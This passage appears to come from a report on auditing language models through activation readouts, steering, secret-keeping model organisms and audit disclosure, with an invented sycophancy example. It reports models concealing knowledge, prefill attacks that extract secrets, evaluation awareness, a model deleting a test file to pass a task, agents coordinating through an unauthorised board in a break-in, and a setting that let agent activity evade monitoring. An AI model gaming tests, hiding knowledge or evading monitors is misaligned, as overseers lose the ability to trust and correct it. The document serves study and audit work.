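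Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, measured how much the choice of layer and token can matter. Dingeto told Gemma-2-9B to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly, then used its activations to work out which options it recognised as correct. At the best layer, 24 of 43, the readout picked the right option 85% of the time when it used each option's last token, 79% when it averaged over the option's tokens, and 53% when it used the first token. In the early layers, the readout did no better than on questions the model could not answer, and in the late layers it fell back towards that level. A developer that used an early layer could truthfully have reported that its readout showed no concealed knowledge.

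Goyal and colleagues, by contrast, detected instructed lies very well from a layer near the output, so the best layer for one question can be a poor choice for another.

A single direction also leaves a large blind subspace, and tools that cover many directions at once can still miss a concept. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a training task in which the model had to repair code without modifying any test files. The model deleted a test file anyway and never mentioned grading in its text. Anthropic examined its activations with an activation verbalizer, a model that describes activations in words, and the verbalizer produced phrases about a grader on about 10% of the tokens. Anthropic also used a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to rule-breaking but none related to grading. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected that the autoencoder was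 too small to have learned the relevant feature. An auditor who had only the autoencoder's readings would have found no evidence that the model was reasoning about a grader.

### Models trained to keep secrets

To test whether internal access reveals things that replies do not, researchers need models whose hidden objectives or knowledge they already know. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden objective or piece of knowledge, and auditors try to uncover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced the format in 2025 with a model trained to conceal its objective. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) used a similar game to compare methods that need activations with methods that do not.

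The experiment used three kinds of model, each trained to keep a secret. One gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. Another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing what the instruction was. The third gave advice that suited a user of one gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. The auditor was a smaller language model that knew what kind of secret to look for. It saw a reply and the results of one method, and had to guess the secret.

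The best methods were prefill attacks, which used no activations. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and the model continues it. When prompts asked for the secret directly, these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time for the hidden instruction and the user's gender. Methods based on activations did better than reading the reply alone, but worse than prefilling. Hardly any method worked on the secret word, although prefilling did better when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

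The activation methods worked poorly partly because of the prompts. A model can refuse to reveal a secret without using the secret, so the secret was present in the activations for only a fraction of the replies. The same could happen in a sycophancy audit. If the auditor asks the assistant whether it flatters people, and the projection is low while it denies doing so, she has learned very little. She should measure the projection when the model has a chance to flatter, such as when it is judging a bad poem.

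An auditor can also overestimate a detection method if it was tested on a model organism that is unusually easy to read. For an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their three kinds of model without mixing in unrelated conversations. This biased the activations so strongly towards the secret that activation methods were unrealistically good at detecting the secret word. A developer that quotes a high detection rate from a specially trained model should show that the trait is not unusually prominent in it.

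In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) got better results from activations on the same kinds of secret. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The researchers trained each oracle on about a million examples from an unmodified model, then applied it to versions with secrets. The oracles named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on internals. For the hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles also matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of the three kinds of secret.

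These gains make oracles useful for finding secrets, but an oracle's failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists. At a 21% success rate, the oracle misses the secret word about four times in five. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has such a secret, and the oracle never names one that isn't there. If the oracle finds no secret, the probability that one exists falls only to 44%. Real oracles often make false guesses because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

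A readout-only auditor could not run an oracle, because an oracle needs whole activations. The developer could run it and return the answers. The auditor should then ask how often the same oracle finds secrets in models known to have them. Prefilling is a simpler request and exposes no activations or weights. It was the strongest method available for two of the three secrets in the study by Cywiński and colleagues.

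### Testing a claim that knowledge is gone

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, which is called unlearning. Wrong answers do not show that unlearning worked, because the model might still encode the right answers without outputting them. Dingeto addresses this with a method from criminal investigation, the Concealed Information Test. An examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger physical response to the true one.

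In the version for language models, the options of a multiple-choice question play the part of the details. Let x_j be the activation at the last token of option j. On questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, Dingeto takes the activation for the correct option, subtracts the average for the wrong options, and averages these differences to get a direction w. For a new question, each option gets the score

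r_j = x_j·w

and the option with the highest score is the one the model is taken to recognise. In an invented example, options A to D score 0.3, 2.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and the model answers C. The readout points to B, and the gap of 1.6 between B and C is a sign that the model may be hiding the answer.

This design suits an auditor who receives only numbers. She needs one number per option, and because she compares options within a question, it doesn't matter where the developer sets the zero point. Ten known questions were enough to find a direction that worked almost as well as one found with 160.

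The table shows how often the readout picked the correct option when the model hid it and after unlearning. The last column gives the same rate for questions whose answers the model had not learned.

| Model | Correct option picked | Questions the model did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models told to answer wrongly | 70% to 87% | 28% to 40% |
| Gemma-2-9B, trained to answer wrongly unless given a trigger | 85% | 30% |
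| Gemma-2-9B, locked with a password by other researchers | 93% | about 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by other researchers to block harmful outputs | 90% | about 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B, after unlearning | 39% | 35% |

The last model's figure was 85% before unlearning. If a developer claimed to have removed some knowledge and the readout still picked the correct option 85% of the time, the auditor could reject the claim. Confirming such a claim is harder, because a result near 35% could mean that the knowledge is gone, that the model never had it, or that the readout has stopped working.

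The readout can fail. On Gemma 3, a few activation entries are so large that they outweigh the rest, and the plain readout picked the concealed answer only 39% of the time. After Dingeto rescaled each entry by its usual spread, the readout picked it 73.5% of the time. An auditor who saw only the plain scores would have badly underestimated what the model recognised.

An auditor can guard against such failures by also testing knowledge that should have survived. When Dingeto unlearned only cybersecurity, recognition of cybersecurity answers fell to 34%, while biology fell from 91% to 68% and chemistry from 76% to 51%. The readout therefore still worked, although the unlearning had evidently damaged neighbouring subjects too. This clear contrast comes from Dingeto's own unlearning of one model. A different unlearning method, applied to zephyr-7b-beta, lowered recognition of biology answers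 only from 91% to 51%.

Even with a working readout, a low result shows only that the readout can no longer pick out the answers. The weights may still hold the knowledge. Other researchers have recovered some unlearned knowledge with light retraining, and Dingeto does not dispute this.

The readout's advantage over outputs was also modest. In telling hidden answers from unknown ones, the readout had an AUROC of 0.89 on the password-locked model, compared with 0.85 for a detector that used only outputs. On the model trained to block harmful outputs, the figures were 0.85 and 0.86. Combining the two detectors raised the AUROC to 0.93 on the first model and 0.90 on the second, so the readout still added some information. To calibrate this detector, the developer has to keep a copy of the model from before the change.

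Developers can also train models so that a readout misses its target, so all these results assume that nobody has done so.

The method might help with one form of sycophancy, where a user insists on a wrong answer and the assistant agrees. If the readout still favours the correct option, the assistant probably recognised the mistake and went along with it, but if it favours the user's answer, ignorance is a better explanation. Dingeto did not test this, so the auditor would first have to show that the readout works on such conversations.

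### Models that recognise a test

A clean result applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way with real users. A model with evaluation awareness may recognise a test and behave better during it. If the assistant flatters less when it recognises a test, its activations will differ too, and even a perfectly accurate sycophancy projection will be low. The replies and the projection would then agree, but both would describe only how the model behaves during the test.

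Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness in automated audits of Mythos Preview, in which another model set up scenarios and played the users. After removing the scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring, the researchers applied the verbalizer just before each of the model's replies and had a language model grade the descriptions. They found no sign of awareness in 83.0% of replies, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and awareness in 7.6%.

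In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, compares a 6.5% rate of unverbalised awareness with a 0.8% rate of verbalised awareness. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a web page that transcribes the system card's chart, 6.5% of replies had only internal signs of awareness, 0.8% had only an explicit statement, and another 0.3%, which Apollo's comparison leaves out, had both. Awareness was therefore explicit in 1.1% of replies, and an auditor who read only the model's text would have missed most of the cases that the verbalizer found.

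The verbalizer rarely raised a false alarm on ordinary work. It indicated awareness in only seven of about 2,700 replies from Anthropic's internal use of its coding assistant. But these were coding sessions, and Anthropic warns that high-stakes conversations with real users might produce more false alarms.

In the audits, 28.7% of separate conversations contained some unverbalised awareness. If the same share of the auditor's 300 cases did, and the model always behaved well in those cases, only about 214 would be evidence of how it behaves outside a test. The bound on the flag rate would rise from 1% to 1.4%, and the bound on the trait from 5.3% to 7.4%. The share could be much higher for some tests. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card that reports very high rates of unverbalised awareness in a test where models have a chance to blackmail someone.

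Evaluation awareness does not always change behaviour, though. Mythos Preview showed particularly high rates of unverbalised awareness in some scenarios, such as those in which it faced being shut down, but Anthropic saw no obvious difference in its alignment scores on them. Anthropic's system card for the later Mythos 5 again reports significant rates of evaluation awareness, which was not always verbalised.

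An auditor might ask for a projection onto an evaluation-awareness direction alongside the sycophancy projection. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built such a readout for Llama-3.3-70B in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. It separated test contexts from deployment contexts with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction and 0.584 for prompt length alone. When they applied it to prompts from four collections used to study deception, it classified 37% of the prompts as test-like in one collection and 81%, 94% and 100% in the others.

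These percentages do not show that the model believed it was being tested. The prompts classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and the readout also responded to maths questions from real users. Anthropic built a similar projection for Mythos Preview and found it "somewhat noisy" and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results. An auditor could use such a projection to choose the more natural-looking of her prompts, but a low value would not show that the model had failed to recognise the test.

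The auditor could also make the test harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a testing setup from the UK AI Security Institute that produces records of a model at work. None of the models tested could reliably tell these records from real deployment data. In the running example, she could adapt real requests for feedback, with users' permission, and check whether the assistant can tell the adapted requests from unaltered ones.

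### From correlation to cause

If the auditor's raters find more flattery in replies with higher projections, they have shown only an association, the lowest rung of the causal ladder that Joshi and colleagues use. A causal claim needs evidence from an intervention.

Researchers have done this with evaluation awareness by editing a model's written reasoning. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research measured how often OpenAI's o3 took covert actions. When the researchers removed reasoning about being evaluated, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

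The starting rates probably differ because researchers can remove such reasoning only where o3 wrote it, and insert it only where o3 did not. If so, runs with and without the reasoning differed by 11.3 percentage points before any editing. Removing the reasoning closed nearly all of that gap, and inserting it closed about half. This is good evidence that the written reasoning affected o3's behaviour, but it does not show that a projection for evaluation awareness would have the same effect, because the researchers changed text rather than activations. Editing also changes the length and flow of the reasoning, so the comparison would be stronger if other runs received edits of the same size on unrelated subjects.

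Steering changes the activations inside the model. When Dingeto added the recognition direction to the tokens of a wrong option, Gemma-2-9B chose that option about 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for 150 random directions. The rate rose with the amount added. The direction can therefore influence the answer, but Dingeto could not establish that it is necessary. A model might flatter users through several mechanisms, for example, and triggering one of them by steering does not show which one it normally uses.

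The developer in the running example could make a more specific test. The average projection fell by 1.3, from 3.1 to 1.8. Suppose that human raters found flattery in 30% of the old version's replies and 12% of the new version's, figures invented for this example. The developer adds 1.3 units of the sycophancy direction to the new version's activations at the middle layer and generates fresh replies. If 27% of them flatter the user, putting the projection back has restored

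(27 − 12) / (30 − 12) ≈ 83%

of the change. If the rate stays near 12%, the fall in the projection accompanied the improvement but did not cause it. The developer should also subtract 1.3 from the old version's activations and see whether flattery falls towards 12%. Both tests assume that a unit means the same thing in the two versions, which the anchors described earlier can help check.

Results from Anthropic show why the developer cannot skip this experiment. Its researchers tried to explain how training had changed Mythos Preview's behaviour by examining individual sparse autoencoder features. They found no clear correlation between how strongly a feature affected behaviour and how much its activity had shifted during training. A feature's effect also often changed as training went on. A large shift in a readout is therefore weak evidence that the readout explains a change in behaviour.

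Strengthening a feature can reduce the behavior it accompanies. One feature responded to unsafe and risky code, and was active when the model searched for login credentials it had no permission to use. Suppressing the feature reduced the searches, but so did moderately strengthening it, because the model began to refuse the task. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and its wrongness. If a sycophancy direction worked similarly, a high projection could accompany either flattery or a deliberate effort to avoid it.

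### Steering against evaluation awareness

Steering might also reveal how a model behaves when it does not recognise a test. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* tried this on a model trained to show a known difference in behaviour between evaluation and deployment. For example, the model learned to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, only during evaluation. Adding a steering vector made it act as if deployed even when it was being evaluated. Success is much harder to recognise with an ordinary model, because nobody knows in advance how it behaves outside a test.

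Anthropic steered an early version of Mythos Preview away from three concepts: being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. The researchers applied a vector for each concept across all layers, at about the greatest strength that did not disrupt the replies. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, while explicit mentions of being tested became less frequent. The largest increase was in cooperation with users who wanted help with misuse. Deception rose only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with steering, the model's overall rate of misaligned behaviour was lower than that of two earlier Claude models without steering.

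Adding any vector can disrupt a model's behaviour, so Anthropic also steered with vectors built from unrelated sentence pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. These vectors had smaller effects, or none that were statistically significant. The comparison is some evidence that recognising tests made Mythos Preview behave somewhat better.

The UK AI Security Institute has since repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model, using the blackmail test, and the results cast doubt on this type of control. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* is a second-hand account in a news article labelled as AI-generated, so its details may be unreliable. According to the article, a vector built from sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness. Steering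 towards the bottom shelf usually led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led GLM-5 to say it was in a test and not blackmail anyone.

If shelf sentences can have that effect, an increase in bad behaviour after steering against evaluation awareness does not show that awareness was the cause. Smith reports that the institute's team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal a real effect. Both results could be correct, since Mythos Preview and GLM-5 are different models and were tested differently.

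The type of control also matters. A commenter on the forum post *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* reported a quick replication that used a vector of random numbers as the control. The random vector raised a power-seeking score from 19 to 24, while the vector under test raised it to 33. Random vectors may be too weak a control, because most of their length lies in directions that the model hardly uses. Vectors built from ordinary sentences are a stricter control because they are more likely to lie in directions the model uses.

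A few controls are not enough when their effects vary this much. As with the 256 random directions earlier, a target vector no different from its controls would have the largest effect 25% of the time with three controls and 5% of the time with 19.

### The case for activations and steerable endpoints

Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need much deeper access because of evaluation awareness. At a minimum, it wants them to have a model's raw reasoning, intermediate activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune the model. If a developer has used steering to reduce evaluation awareness in its own tests, Apollo wants outsiders to have an interface that lets them run the model with the same kind of steering. It also proposes, as a general rule, that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer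 can show that they don't need it.

Apollo argues for access to activations because a model can recognise a test without this appearing in its reasoning, and because safety training may suppress the signs of a bad goal without removing the goal. It also expects activations to be harder to disguise through training than outputs. Apollo notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires state-of-the-art evaluations, and suggests that regulators issue guidance on what access this implies. It expects that protected, isolated environments could keep the developer's secrets safe.

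Apollo wants evaluators to assume that evaluation awareness is always present and always materially affects black-box results, which goes further than the evidence. The edits to o3's reasoning show that the effect can be large, but most of Mythos Preview's replies showed no sign of awareness, and steering against it had moderate effects. Activations alone would not settle the question, because Anthropic's projection and its verbalizer agreed only weakly. Apollo evaluates models for the leading developers and would use the access it recommends.

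The parity rule has the strongest support. If a developer cites a steering experiment as evidence that its model is safe, an outsider who can't repeat the experiment has to take the result on trust. The dispute over control vectors shows why repeating experiments matters, because the institute could test Anthropic's method only on a model with public weights.

### An endpoint that returns only replies

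A developer can offer a steerable endpoint without revealing any activations. The auditor sends a prompt and chooses a vector and a strength, the developer steers the model on its own servers, and the auditor receives the reply. The auditor in the running example could use such an endpoint to test both the causal claim and the effect of evaluation awareness.

She can write the sentence pairs for the control vectors herself and have the developer compute the vectors from them. The developer then can't pick controls that make its result look better, and she never sees the vectors. The developer scales all of them to the same length and gives them random codes, so that the people rating the replies for flattery don't know which vector produced which reply. These results are invented, with 400 replies for each vector:

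| Steering applied to the new version | Replies that flatter |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| 19 control vectors | 9% to 16% |
| Evaluation awareness, subtracted | 21% |

With 400 replies and a rate of 12%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so most of the variation among the controls could be chance. The 21% is well above all of them. The auditor could conclude that steering against evaluation awareness made this version flatter users more, and that its clean test results may understate how much it flatters real users. She could not assume that the rate in real use is 21%, because steering may reduce awareness only partly or push the model into states that ordinary conversations never produce.

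The experiment would require 8,400 replies, including the 400 without steering. She could reduce the raters' work by having a language model rate most of the replies and people check a sample. She should also test several steering strengths in both directions, since effects can reverse as the strength grows. She should give the steered model some ordinary tasks too. If a vector makes the assistant bad at arithmetic as well as more flattering, general disruption could explain the flattery.

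A result of no change would be another claim of absence, and it could have several explanations. The assistant's flattery may not depend on recognising a test, the steering may have been too weak, or the vector may not match how this model represents tests. The endpoint might also have ignored the vector. To rule that out, the auditor can include a vector with an obvious effect, such as switching from English to French, and have someone with access to the committed weights repeat a few of the runs.

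A steerable endpoint is riskier for the developer than a readout because it lets an outsider change the model's behaviour. Anthropic's steering made Mythos Preview more willing to help with misuse, and a vector that weakened refusal could do far more damage. The developer could approve each vector in advance, cap its strength, and limit the prompts to requests for feedback on users' work and opinions. Those limits would barely hinder an auditor testing for sycophancy, but one testing for dangerous capabilities would need the isolated environment that Apollo describes.

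## Writing the audit finding

Most people who rely on an audit finding never see the evidence behind it. A company choosing an assistant may read only one sentence of the finding, so that sentence should claim no more than the evidence supports. Readers who want to check the finding should also be able to find out how the auditor reached it.

### What to disclose

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want every audit report to state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The scope should list what the auditor left out and why, including any access the developer denied. Goyal and colleagues mention "audit cards", a proposed standard format that records the level and type of access.

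A finding based on readouts needs more detail, because choices such as the layer or the pooling rule can change the number. The table gives invented entries for the running example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 2, with version 1 for comparison, both under the standard system prompt |
| Prompts | 400 by the developer, which it used during development; 900 by the auditor (600 requests for feedback, 300 medical) |
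| Probe | Sycophancy direction, built and held by the developer; the auditor never saw it |
| Commitments | Weights, direction, message format, pooling rule and threshold on 2 March; auditor's prompts revealed on 9 March |
| Layer and pooling | One middle layer, mean over the reply's tokens |
| Recomputation | 59 random projections per version, by a third party; no difference above 0.01 |
| Threshold | 4.5 |
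| Detection rate | 40% (20 of 50 replies that doctors had labelled as flattering) |
| False-positive rate | 0.3% (3 of 1,000 non-flattering replies) |
| Refused | Projections for individual tokens |
| Redacted | The exact layer number |

The dates show that the developer finalized the model before seeing the auditor's prompts. The auditor should also explain how each refusal by the developer limits the finding. For example, if the developer withheld projections for individual tokens, she could not use them to look for short bursts of flattery in long replies.

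Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. This finding should lapse if the developer changes the weights or the standard system prompt.

### "The model has low sycophancy"

The developer wants the auditor to sign the sentence "The model has low sycophancy". In this example, which again uses invented figures, the recomputed sample supports the averages of 1.8 and 3.1. The direction separates flattering replies from criticism with an AUROC of 0.94, but from deserved praise with only 0.68. Raters who don't know which version wrote each reply judge 30% of version 1's replies to the 600 feedback prompts to be flattering, and 12% of version 2's.

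The evidence does not support the developer's wording:

- **"Sycophancy"** is the developer's name for a direction that responds largely to praise. The raters' judgements are better evidence of sycophancy, but only for the kinds of request she tested.
- **"Low"** needs a limit, and nobody set one before the test. A rate of 12% might be acceptable in a chat app but not in a product that grades students' essays.
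- **"Has"** suggests a lasting disposition. The auditor observed behaviour in a test, which the model may have recognised as one.
- **"The model"** covers every system prompt a customer might write, and she tested one.

She could sign this instead:

> We wrote 600 requests for feedback, and raters judged 12% of version 2's replies to be flattering (95% interval: 9% to 15%). Our checks support the developer's reported average projection of 1.8 on its own 400 prompts. We do not treat that figure as a measure of sycophancy, because the projection also responds to deserved praise.

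If the developer had committed to a limit of 20% before the test, she could have added that the rate was below it.

### A claim of change and a claim of absence

The developer also proposes "Our new training reduced sycophancy by 42%". The 42% is the fall in the projection from 3.1 to 1.8, which depends on an arbitrary zero. To show that the new training was responsible, the developer would need to compare version 2 with a model that differed only in that training. The auditor could sign:

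> On the same 600 prompts, the share of replies that raters judged flattering fell from 30% in version 1 to 12% in version 2, a difference of 18 percentage points (95% interval: 13 to 23). We did not test what caused the change.

She might add that the anchored projection fell from 0.42 to 0.20. She should also report whether deserved praise became rarer, since that could explain both falls.

For hospitals, the developer wants to claim that version 2 "does not flatter users about medical decisions". Only a doctor can judge many of these replies, so the auditor relied on the readout, which flagged none of the replies to her 300 medical prompts. But the readout had detected only 40% of the known cases of flattery, and the 95% interval for that rate goes down to 28%. Dividing the 0.99% upper bound on the flag rate by 28% gives about 3.5%. She could sign:

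> The readout flagged no flattery in version 2's replies to 300 medical prompts. It detected only 20 of 50 known cases, so up to about 4% of replies to such prompts could still contain flattery. We did not test long conversations or determine whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

If the assistant answers a million such questions a month, 4% is 40,000 replies.

### Declining to conclude

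Sometimes the auditor cannot support even a weaker version of a claim. She could then write:

> We reach no conclusion on whether [claim]. Our evidence would look much the same if the claim were false, because [reason]. [Further test or access] could settle the question. This finding is not evidence for or against the claim.

For example, the developer might claim that version 2 flatters less because its activations moved along the sycophancy direction, but refuse to let anyone steer the model. The auditor should then write that she could not verify the claim because she saw only a correlation, and that she would need a steerable endpoint to test it. If the problem is too few cases, she should say how many more she needs. She should say that more cases would not help if the readout cannot distinguish the possibilities at all.

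She should publish these statements with her other findings. Otherwise the public will see only the claims she could confirm.

### How internal evidence can mislead a report's author

Even a carefully worded finding can cite irrelevant evidence. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested this with a language model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, as the auditor. The model read 60 passages from AI laws and policies and reported on the issues each one raised, such as duties and exceptions. It wrote ten reports on each passage, with different evidence each time.

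The "surface" evidence consisted of key sentences from the passage, with notes. The internal evidence described how a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, processed the passage, and included readable labels for its active sparse-autoencoder features. In the shuffled condition, the internal evidence came from a different passage, and the auditor model was not told. Human reviewers scored four kinds of report from 1 to 5, with higher scores being better on every measure except misuse.

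| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Shuffled internal | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The misuse scores in the first and last rows partly follow from the design. The score measures misuse of internal evidence, so a report without such evidence could hardly misuse it, and a report that cited shuffled evidence was bound to misuse it.

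More worryingly, 39 of the 60 shuffled reports scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. In these reports, the auditor model drew correct conclusions about the passage but supported them with evidence about a different one. Only three of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. A reader who checked only whether the conclusions were plausible would probably have accepted most of them.

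The number of citations did not reveal the problem either. Reports cited an average of about 10.1 pieces of evidence with the right internal evidence and 9.7 with the shuffled evidence, compared with 3.9 with surface evidence alone. The auditor model also cited evidence with readable labels more often. With all the internal evidence, it cited 93% of the available sparse-autoencoder entries but only 3% of the steering results. A number called a "sycophancy projection" may also be persuasive because its label is readable.

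Supplying both kinds of evidence made reports slightly more useful than supplying surface evidence alone. Yoo cautions that the combined evidence had about 23 items on average, compared with three for surface evidence, so the amount of evidence may explain the gain.

The study used one small language model as the auditor and did not test whether human auditors make the same mistake. The passages also contained the answers, whereas in a sycophancy audit the internal evidence may be the only evidence on some questions. The experiment therefore identifies a risk but does not estimate how often professional auditors would cite irrelevant readouts.

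An auditor can use a similar control on her own draft. She gives a colleague the replies with the projections shuffled among them and asks for a finding. If the colleague still concludes that high projections accompany flattery, the projections did not contribute to that conclusion. Shuffling leaves the average at 1.8, so she should substitute another model's projections to test a claim about the average.

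### Reviewing the developer's own case

Published reviews by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, illustrate some of these principles. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR mainly judged the case Anthropic had made, as the auditor in the running example does when she starts from the developer's 400 projections.

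METR rated each major claim separately for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and whether METR agreed. It agreed that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". But it marked itself "Uncertain" on the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, partly because the model might recognise artificial test scenarios.

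In a review of another Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged the report's conclusion separately from the evidence for it. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one.

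The sabotage review also explains how METR judged Anthropic's five redactions. METR considered what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. METR found that the redacted material had little influence on its conclusions.

Private evidence is harder for readers to assess. METR dropped or softened several criticisms after Anthropic answered its questions privately. It marked where it had done this, so readers know that further evidence exists, though they cannot check it.

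Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the review. It obtained only one redaction, the rewording of a minor point, and METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto. Even if a veto goes unused, readers cannot know whether a more critical review would have been published. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was produced under a better arrangement, in which the participating companies had no right to approve it, although METR says that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

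### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated for six days.

OpenAI chose the period METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded earlier use of such message boards during training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and it limited the report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR states at the start of the report that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This statement is more useful than a list of redactions alone, but readers have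 to take METR's word for it.

METR also explains how it got its data. The researchers first had about 285 transcripts OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts found through a simple search for use of the message board. To check how complete the collection was, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor could check a developer's selection of replies in a similar way.

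The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that Sol had misled the researchers. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would require complete transcripts, staff interviews, searches of the training data and the ability to run every model involved.

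### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, the auditor has access to more information and relies less on trust.

| Level | Typical length and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several model versions, some internal information | Three weeks of tests found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Intentional concealment |
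| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal documents, interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's own capability tests | Problems outside the sampled areas, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access, authority to examine anything | The company has no hidden training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware, surprise inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Completely new methods of evasion |

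Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now. Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1 and $1 million or more for AAL-2.

The finding in the running example belongs at AAL-1. Recomputing a sample of the developer's results is an AAL-2 method, but the auditor spent only weeks on the work and did not examine how the company makes decisions. She should write "limited assurance" beside her conclusions. At a higher level, she would take less on trust, but a direction that responds to praise would not measure sycophancy any better.

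### Embedded assessments and independence

An auditor could avoid many of the limits on readouts by working inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work. An embedded evaluator could read the code that computes the projection, choose another layer, or build a new direction.

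METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The staff member found that changing one setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR considered this flaw very hard to spot without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators.

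The main objection is that these evaluators may lose their independence. Goyal and colleagues describe a trade-off between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and a larger number of outside auditors with less access but more independence. METR's Hugging Face report is an example. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, and it stands by its conclusions. But it acknowledges that its need for good relationships with developers, and its concern about discouraging them from inviting investigators, affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction.

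Charnock and colleagues reply that developers and evaluators can protect independence by agreeing on terms in advance. They want evaluators to keep editorial control and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Developers could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and evaluators would state whether any redaction was material. Assessments would be continuous, so evaluators would depend less on an invitation for each new investigation.

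These terms would limit a developer's direct control over a report, but an evaluator might still soften a criticism to preserve the relationship. The same paper mentions exit clauses that could let a developer withdraw before publication and so regain much of that control.

Two organisations could divide the work of an audit based on readouts. An embedded evaluator could recompute the projections and inspect the code, and an outside auditor could write the prompts, arrange the ratings and sign the finding. The auditor would still depend on the evaluator's checks, so her disclosures should name the evaluator and describe the terms of its access.
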